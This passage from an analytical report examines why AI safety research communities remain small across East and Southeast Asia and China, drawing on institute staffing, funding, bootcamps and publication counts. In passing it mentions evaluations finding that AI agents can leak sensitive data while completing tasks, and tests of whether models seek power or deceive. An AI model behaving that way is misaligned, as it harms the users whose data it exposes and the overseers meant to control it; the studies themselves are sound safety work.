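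Researchers in Tokyo have difficulty getting foreign funding. Koskinen estimates that winning a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work. Some researchers don't know that foreign funders would consider them, and others can't legally or practically accept foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules. Rogers's visa problem in 2023 was therefore not unusual. A Japanese charity that applied on researchers' behalf and passed the money on could remove some of these obstacles, and volunteers have begun the paperwork for one.

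Japan's government has set aside far more for AI safety than the $2.1 million the volunteers are asking for. It founded the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, following the British summit on AI safety and talks among the G7 countries (AISI Japan, 2025). The institute's supplementary budget rose from ¥380 million for 2024 to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) for 2025. In April 2026 it had 31 staff, some of whom also held other jobs, and the prime minister wanted it to grow to around 200. The volunteers' request would be less than 4 per cent of the 2025 budget, but the institute gives no grants.

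According to Koskinen, companies and ministries lend the institute many of its staff, some of its leaders are still executives at large technology companies, and many employees have little interest in AI safety. Koskinen's own community would like some of the money, but this harsh judgement rests partly on conversations with people who work at the institute. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them for weaknesses, but no evaluation of any of the most advanced models.

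Other state researchers work on safety as part of their existing jobs. AISI Japan's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists at least 12 projects at three national research institutes. The projects include fact-checking chatbots' answers, building datasets for safety tests and setting standards. A count of only those researchers who work on existential risk would leave out most of these people, so Japan's apparent shortage of safety researchers depends partly on how safety research is defined, as India's does.

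### South Korea: an institute before a community

Volunteers in Japan started working on AI safety a year before the government did, but in South Korea volunteers are hard to find. Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory of local groups, *In-person AI safety communities*, was last updated in March 2026, and its East Asian entries are mostly in Tokyo, Taipei, Hong Kong and mainland China. Seoul was also missing from a regional training course's list of 12 target cities, which included Tokyo, Taipei and Hong Kong. However, the directory is in English and could easily miss a group that meets and advertises in Korean.

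South Korea's government opened the Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) in Pangyo, south of Seoul, in November 2024. According to The Korea Times (2025), its work covers misuse of AI and loss of control, so its official remit is closer to the field's usual concerns than that of the Indian programmes. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* adds the commercial purpose of helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad.

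The first staff of South Korea's AI safety institute were established researchers from other fields who didn't need a bootcamp to get the job. The institute belongs to ETRI, a state electronics research institute, which lent it eight people at the start. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* reports a plan for 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was a professor of information security. Taewhi Lee, who leads the institute's work on a safety framework, has a doctorate in computer science from Seoul National University and specialised in processing large amounts of data, according to SCAI's *Taewhi Lee* (2025).

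By September 2026, South Korea's institute had only six technical evaluators, compared with 200 at the British institute and 34 at the American one (Edaily, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, 2026). ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026), a report on calls to strengthen the country's testing, links the figures to Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly's science committee.

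South Korea's six government evaluators amount to one for every nine million people, about the same as in the United States, which has one for every ten million. Britain is the exception, with one for every 350,000. Six is still very few for a government that planned to spend 2.3 trillion won on AI research that year. The United States has far more safety researchers than South Korea because its companies, charities and universities employ them, and South Korea seems to lack such employers.

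Outsiders may also have missed some of the Korean work because the institute kept its evaluations of AI models private from its launch until June 2026, when it decided to start releasing them (ZDNet Korea, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, 2026). Anyone counting Korean safety researchers by their publications would have found little sign of them.

The universities are a possible second source of researchers. Anthropic, the American AI company, agreed to give up to 60 researchers access to its Claude models through the National AI Research Lab, a consortium of KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei and POSTECH. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* lists alignment and model evaluation among the subjects, but also general research on advanced AI. If 12 of the 60 chose safety, that would be twice the number of evaluators at the institute. However, free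 access to a model doesn't cover salaries, and it is unclear how much safety research these universities did before.

In July 2026 nearly 200 people attended a one-day alignment workshop in Seoul. FAR.AI, the California group that employs one of the Indian researchers mentioned earlier, held it alongside a major machine-learning conference. The conference had drawn researchers from around the world, so attendance at the workshop is a poor guide to local interest. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the day, names 26 speakers, panellists and moderators. It identifies only Kim with a Korean organisation, while three worked for Chinese universities or companies.

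Kim told the workshop about his institute's six-month study with Singapore. The two teams separately tested whether AI agents leak private data in 12 scenarios, and both found that an agent can complete its task perfectly while giving away sensitive information. In October the Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants (Akinai 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). These are small numbers for two of the world's leading technology powers, but the people involved have paid jobs, unlike most of the volunteers in Tokyo.

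### Do government institutes bring people in?

In both Japan and South Korea, government has employed more people in AI safety than philanthropy has. Japan's institute had up to 31 staff when the groups outside it could pay for 2.5. South Korea's has at least six evaluators, and there is no sign of a donor-funded group of that size. In France and Argentina, by contrast, bootcamps and student groups came first.

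Government jobs address two of the main obstacles in Tokyo by offering security and not requiring anyone to apply to a foundation in California. They are also less useful for testing explanations of why people had stayed away. A database researcher whose employer moves her to a safety institute may not have been interested in the field or waiting for a job in it, and she may return to databases in two years. The institutes could help by publishing how many staff volunteered for the work and how many stay in it after their secondments end.

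Money also has less effect when an institute can't use it to create research posts. Japan's safety budget grew about 23-fold in a year, while 60 researchers there went largely unpaid. India's call for safety projects drew more than 400 proposals, and an open competition for small research grants, held in Japanese, would directly test how many qualified people Japan has.

### Singapore, the Philippines and Vietnam

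Southeast Asia is a better place to compare the effect of language. Universities in Singapore and the Philippines teach largely in English, while Vietnamese students mostly learn it as a foreign language. The Philippines and Vietnam have roughly similar populations, and both are much poorer than Singapore, so if English were the main barrier, Filipinos should have joined the field well before the Vietnamese.

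They don't seem to have done so. The directory of local groups lists AI Safety Diliman in the Philippines and three groups in Vietnam: a national group called AnToàn.AI, the Hanoi AI Safety Network and a student group at a science university in Hanoi. Vietnam also had three sites in the June 2026 hackathon, while the Philippines had none. The Hanoi network has had four Apart fellows, but there seems to be no similar count of placements for the Philippines.

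This is fairly good evidence that a shared language is not enough to create a community. It is weaker evidence that language doesn't matter, because the Vietnamese who joined were probably those who read English well. The three groups could also be the result of three or four energetic organisers. Figures on applicants would be better evidence, but the groups in Hanoi and Diliman don't appear to have published any.

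Singapore has more money than either country and its own safety institute. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a shared office, holds regular talks and hackathons. There is also a less active student group at Singapore Management University. The 2025 ML4Good camp in Singapore had 14 participants, compared with about 20 at a typical European camp. ML4Good also expected to hold a camp in East Asia in 2026.

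A proposal for another Singaporean bootcamp, STARA, suggests that its organisers saw a gap in local recruitment. They proposed a four-week course in June 2025 for people who were "more local and more junior", including students at the two main universities and people considering jobs at the government's institute. They hoped a visible success would persuade officials to support the field. The plan relied on donors to get started and treated government as the eventual employer. It is unclear whether the course took place.

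The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) offers the best chance to compare these cities. It is a free 14-week course for people who can't leave a job or move abroad. Students meet in their own city every Saturday, learn to build and study neural networks, and finish with a project. TARA began in Melbourne and Sydney in 2025 and expanded to Tokyo, Manila and Singapore in 2026. According to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, in late February 2026 it had accepted about 75 people for six cities and still had nine places, although applications were due to close in January.

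Each city had only about 14 places and all six still had room, so large numbers of qualified people in the region do not appear to have been waiting for a course. But applicants needed strong programming skills and 14 free Saturdays, and the three Australian cities had empty places too. Koskinen says that the Tokyo class suffered from low public awareness and a lack of English-speaking student groups to recruit from. The organisers could largely settle whether demand was weaker in Asia by publishing the number of applications for each city, since the course, price and year were the same everywhere.

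*Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that nine of 15 TARA graduates from 2025 had found a fellowship or a safety job within a year, but all 15 had studied in Australia. TARA's first Asian classes were due to finish in June 2026, so similar figures for Tokyo, Manila and Singapore won't exist until the middle of 2027.

### Robots, Shinto and official approval

People explaining the low Japanese turnout often mention culture. After the 2023 conference, Conjecture's organisers wrote that Japan is more optimistic about technology than the West, and that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto lead people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and friendly. They quoted a senior researcher at RIKEN: "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible."

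Conjecture cites no survey for this, and the quotation fits the theory less well than it first seems to. Many AI safety researchers would agree that nobody could control a superintelligence, and they see this as the main reason to worry. The disagreement is about what would happen next.

Koskinen draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same culture, expecting the Japanese public to be easier to persuade than the public in most Western countries because it is cautious about technology. Krakovna (2017), in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI, although most cared more about near-term ethics. Japanese culture doesn't explain much if it can account for people either ignoring AI risk or taking it seriously.

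The questionnaire from the 2023 conference is the closest thing to survey evidence in these accounts. Most respondents said the event had left them feeling that alignment was urgent and wanting to direct their research towards it. This suggests that cultural resistance was not deep, since a weekend would probably not have overcome deep resistance. But the respondents were English speakers whom Araya had picked, they were answering their hosts, and the summary doesn't separate Japanese replies on this question from Western ones.

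One way to test whether culture explains why Japan and South Korea have so few AI safety researchers would be to ask machine-learning researchers in Tokyo, Seoul and Toronto, each in their own language, how likely they think loss of control over AI is and whether they would take a safety job at their current salary. This would be more useful than a general poll about robots, since people can like household robots and still fear an AI system that its makers can't control. If the Japanese and Korean researchers gave similar answers to the Canadians, culture could not explain much of the difference in numbers. If they thought the risk just as high but were less willing to take the job, the reason might be the field's reputation or its insecure careers.

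Vocabulary may explain some of what looks like a cultural difference. Participants in 2023 complained that "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese, which made it harder to see what a misaligned system would be. ALIGN has since adopted a phrase that may work better, "intelligence symbiosis", and opened a chapter on it in January 2026. According to ALIGN, the chapter is based on a manifesto that calls for humans and AIs to protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. The manifesto expresses a hope of living alongside AI similar to the RIKEN researcher's, but still treats catastrophe as possible. If the chapter attracts Japanese researchers who had ignored the older message, that would support the version of the cultural explanation in which organisers need to start from local ideas.

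A related claim is that people in Japan and South Korea wait for official approval before joining something new. If so, AI Safety Tokyo should have grown after the government opened its own institute in February 2024, but its average attendance stayed at seven. This is weak evidence against the claim, because AI Safety Tokyo is one small group run by foreigners, and people who respect official channels might have gone to the institute's events instead. The size of the two institutes doesn't strongly support the claim either, because many of their staff were seconded and may have had little choice about joining.

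## China and the worldwide count of safety papers

Authors at Chinese institutions published more than four and a half times as many English-language AI safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), an American research group. China had a fellowship and some local groups, but nothing like the series of camps in Europe. This suggests that AI safety research can grow substantially in a country with few bootcamps and fellowships.

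How much this shows about the bootcamps depends on ETO's definition of safety, which is much broader than the one most of the bootcamps' funders use.

### What counts as a safety article

ETO counts research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. This includes aligning systems with human intentions and keeping them under control, which most technical bootcamps teach. It also includes work on explainability, unwanted bias and robustness, meaning whether a system still works when its inputs are unfamiliar or malicious. A method for explaining why a program flagged a lung scan could count, even if its inventors had never thought about people losing control of AI.

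The definition is narrower than the bootcamps' in that it leaves out AI's indirect effects on society and most research on public policy. It would probably exclude much of the work that ML4Good's governance camps prepare people for, as well as papers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that interested people at the Ooty retreat.

A computer program classifies the articles. Staff first labelled 2,806 by hand, using titles and abstracts. They then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on particular words, and trained a model on the labels those rules produced. ETO's *Documentation* reports that in a test the model found 80 per cent of the safety articles, and that 73 per cent of the articles it picked out were about safety. Two people labelling the same article disagreed roughly a quarter of the time.

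These errors matter less for comparing countries, as long as they are similar everywhere, but they could distort estimates of growth over time. If researchers started describing ordinary work on reliability as "trustworthy AI", a model trained on keywords might count more safety papers even though the research had hardly changed.

ETO credits an article to a country if at least one author works at an institution there. An article by authors in Beijing and Boston counts once each for China and the United States, and one by an Indian student at Stanford counts only for the United States. The count omits articles published only in Chinese, so China's true total is higher.

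### Growth in safety and in AI generally

China published more than twice as many AI articles of all kinds in 2024 as in 2019, so its safety output would have more than doubled even if safety's share of Chinese AI research had stayed the same. The table combines the safety figures with ETO's count of all English-language AI articles, and the last two columns are calculated from both.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Growth in safety's share of AI articles | Safety's share, 2019–2024 |
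|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 23% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 112% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 67% | 3.9% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 407% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 66% | 3.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | 88% | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | 62% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | 102% | 1.6% |
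| South Korea | Under 931 | Not listed | 87% | Not known | Under 2% |

The number of Chinese AI safety articles grew by a factor of 4.65 while the number of Chinese AI articles grew by a factor of 2.19, so safety's share of Chinese AI research slightly more than doubled. The overall growth of AI research accounts for about a third of the growth in safety articles in China, compared with just over half in the United States.

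Brazil isn't among the ten leading countries in either count, so it also had fewer than 931 safety articles.

Safety's share grew in all nine countries with complete figures. It grew most in India, China and Japan, which had the lowest shares over the period and so had the most room to catch up. It grew least in the United States and Britain, which have most of the field's employers and best-known programmes.

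The European figures don't show much effect from the bootcamps. In Italy, which ML4Good added to its host countries only in 2025, safety's share grew almost as fast as in Germany, which had a camp in 2023. A large effect was unlikely because the camps were small. The first two French camps had 36 trainees, and if each had published a safety article by 2024, those articles would have made up about 3 per cent of the French total. A camp could double the number of people in France working on loss of control without visibly changing ETO's figures.

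India's nearly sixteenfold growth started from a very small number. If the growth was steady, Indian institutions went from about 65 safety articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024. That is still a large increase for a country whose first university reading groups opened in 2023. But only 4 per cent of the Indian articles were among the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide, compared with about 14 per cent of both the American and the Chinese ones.

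China's growth includes widely cited papers. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 145 articles in the most-cited tenth, more than any other organisation in the world, while Carnegie Mellon had 126. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, since a country with many researchers also has many people to cite its work.

China still devotes a much smaller share of its AI research to safety than the United States does. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used a different method and put China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36 per cent by 2025, so the gap may be even wider than ETO's figures suggest. One reason may be that more Chinese AI research applies existing methods to industry. For example, the State Grid, China's main electricity company, published more AI articles than the technology company Baidu.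 Chinese researchers may also be less interested in safety, but the two explanations can't be distinguished from the count.

English doesn't explain the shares well. Germany's is higher than Britain's or Canada's, while India's is the lowest in the table.

ETO found American authors on 40 per cent of safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* gave 30 per cent for 2018 to 2023. The latest figure is 21 per cent, while China's has stayed at 12 per cent throughout. Comparing these editions is not a reliable way to measure America's decline, because ETO has changed how it identifies authors' institutions, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. That change may account for part of the drop.

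### Who did the Chinese research

Universities and state institutes did most of China's AI safety research. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were the largest Chinese contributors, with 588 and 494 articles. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together contributed to at most 363, about 5 per cent of the Chinese total.

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) counted only safety research on large general-purpose models and on AI for science, a narrower range that is closer to what the bootcamps teach. It found an average of six Chinese papers a month from April 2023, rising to nearly 15 a month in the six months before its publication in May 2024. That is about 130 papers in just over a year. ETO's figures imply roughly 1,500 to 2,000 Chinese safety articles a year at that time, so fewer than a tenth were about the most advanced models.

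The narrower count probably misses some relevant work because it excludes studies of smaller models. It also includes some papers on watermarks and deepfakes, which many people worried about loss of control would leave out. But other papers are close to the field's central concerns. Researchers at Tianjin University tested whether language models seek power or would cooperate with other AI systems. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built a test that covers biological and chemical harms.

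Zhou and colleagues identified 11 research groups that each had a senior researcher behind at least three such papers. Most were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. In eight, a leading safety researcher had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or ranked among the most-cited 2 per cent in their field. These researchers already had laboratories and students, so they could take up safety without a bootcamp, a stipend or a foreign mentor.

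Regulation gave companies another reason to pay for safety work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The 2023 rules require providers to assess their systems, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that more than 6,000 companies were on the government's list of approved providers by March 2026, and that other firms were selling help with registration.

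Much of this work is censorship or routine compliance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reports that CAICT, a government think tank, tested models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The usual Chinese term for AI safety also means AI security, which makes it harder to tell which work counts as safety. Testing whether a model will discuss a banned subject still teaches some of the skills needed to test whether it will help make a poison.

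In February 2026 CAICT moved closer to the field's usual concerns by adding deception and loss of control to its testing framework, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The next month China's main standards body for AI safety set up a working group on the subject, led by the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both changes came too late to explain growth up to 2024, but they could create more demand for safety researchers.

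Chinese scientists had also been reading the field's English texts for some time. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who advised the government on AI, published an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence that drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2023 prominent Chinese academics signed an American non-profit's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and China sent a delegation to the Bletchley Park summit.

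Singer and colleagues think these contacts helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. If they are right, the Chinese case supports the personal-contacts part of the language and network explanation. Leading professors could read English and were invited to meetings abroad. A student at a provincial university may have had neither advantage, so a bootcamp might help that student more than it would help anyone at Tsinghua.

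The cultural explanation has less support in China. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Yao is influential, but his is only one view. In a Chinese media poll in March 2024, 63 per cent agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control, but most respondents were young and the question didn't define the term.

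### Concordia AI and foreign money

China's main field-building organisation is Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote the 2024 report. The company ran what it describes as China's first AI safety fellowship and co-hosted a day of talks on alignment at a major Beijing AI conference in June 2023. In spring 2026 it was about to hire seven more people. It doesn't seem to have published how many fellows it trained or where they work now, so its effect on the number of Chinese researchers is unknown.

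Tse and his co-authors wrote that no government or political group funded Concordia, and that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They didn't list any donors, so foreign philanthropy may have paid for some of its work. The fees may also give Concordia an interest in presenting Chinese safety research favourably, which the report acknowledges.

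Nobody seems to have published a total for foreign donations to Chinese safety research. Even if foreign donors had paid for all of the 130 or so papers in Concordia's narrower count, they would have paid for less than a tenth of the Chinese articles in ETO's broader count for the same period. To explain most of the growth in ETO's count, donors would have had to fund a large share of ordinary university research on robustness and explainability, and there is no sign that they did.

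Some foreign money was commercial, as one of the 11 research groups belongs to Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China. The Chinese government funds much more research in general. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* cites an estimate that it spends the same order of magnitude on AI research and development as the American government.

China is therefore good evidence that a country doesn't need bootcamps or American philanthropy before its researchers will work on safety in the broad sense. The same is fairly well supported for safety research on advanced models, since established groups did much of that research. China's example can't show whether programmes would have added anything. With more fellowships, the country might have had 30 papers a month on advanced models instead of 15.

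The Chinese case still fits the supply-side explanation, because the money, mentors and posts can come from any source. A doctoral student in Beijing could be paid to write a safety paper in an existing laboratory, while a student in Bogotá with the same interests might have needed an American donor to pay for a supervisor's time.

Japan had jobs and research money too, and its universities and companies produced 931 safety articles. Yet in 2023 the founder of AI Safety Tokyo knew of nobody else there who shared his interest. Most of the people who wrote those articles were probably studying subjects such as robustness or fairness and had no contact with the field. Some could perhaps move to research on loss of control faster than a beginner could learn machine learning.

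### The same gaps in research on AI bias

Research on AI bias deals with present harms rather than extinction. If the culture of AI safety were the main thing keeping Latin Americans, Africans and South Asians out of the field, more of them should turn up in research on bias.

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Nepal, examined 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all published since 2015, and recorded where each paper's first author worked. One of the most cited papers was by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, so the sample includes work by a leading critic of AI safety.

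| Country of first author | Papers on AI bias | Share of 692 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 337 | 49% |
| China | 51 | 7% |
| Britain | 47 | 7% |
| Germany | 39 | 6% |
| India | 20 | 3% |
| Italy | 18 | 3% |

Few authors came from Latin America, Africa or South Asia. India had the most papers of any country in these regions. Americans dominated most in general research on fairness, where the field develops many of its definitions and tests, and where 58 per cent of papers had an American first author.

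This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI safety's own style or backers explain most of the gap. In Latin America, for example, bias and surveillance are central to the public debate about AI, but few of the region's researchers appear in this literature either. Both fields need trained researchers, time to write papers and contacts with people who already publish, and these are easier to find in rich countries. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier study of fairness in medical AI in which 82 per cent of authors were from high-income countries.

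The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases. They acknowledge that they can't fully tell whether research is missing or just unrecorded. For example, a Brazilian who studies bias may publish in a Portuguese-language law journal or help draft a bill. Shrestha and colleagues think a wider search would reduce the imbalance but probably not reverse it.

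Culture could also be a barrier in both fields, though for different reasons. Bias research has its own American assumptions, such as the racial categories used in studies of American courts and hospitals. Someone in Lima might find these as remote as arguments about superintelligence.

AI safety also appears to be the more concentrated field. First authors from China, Germany and Italy alone account for 108 of the bias papers, or 16 per cent. In McAleese's 2022 headcount, groups that started in non-English-speaking countries had 8 per cent of the named technical staff. These figures count papers and jobs respectively, and cover different years, but the comparison is consistent with some obstacle specific to AI safety. The obstacle could be the field's culture, or that a few donors based near San Francisco paid for most of its jobs.

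Money and jobs don't determine which subjects researchers choose, either. Chinese researchers were first authors of 17 per cent of the papers on bias in language models but only about 1 per cent of those on fairness in general, although Chinese universities could presumably afford both kinds of research. The difference may reflect China's strength in language technology, or political reasons may make fairness a less attractive subject there.
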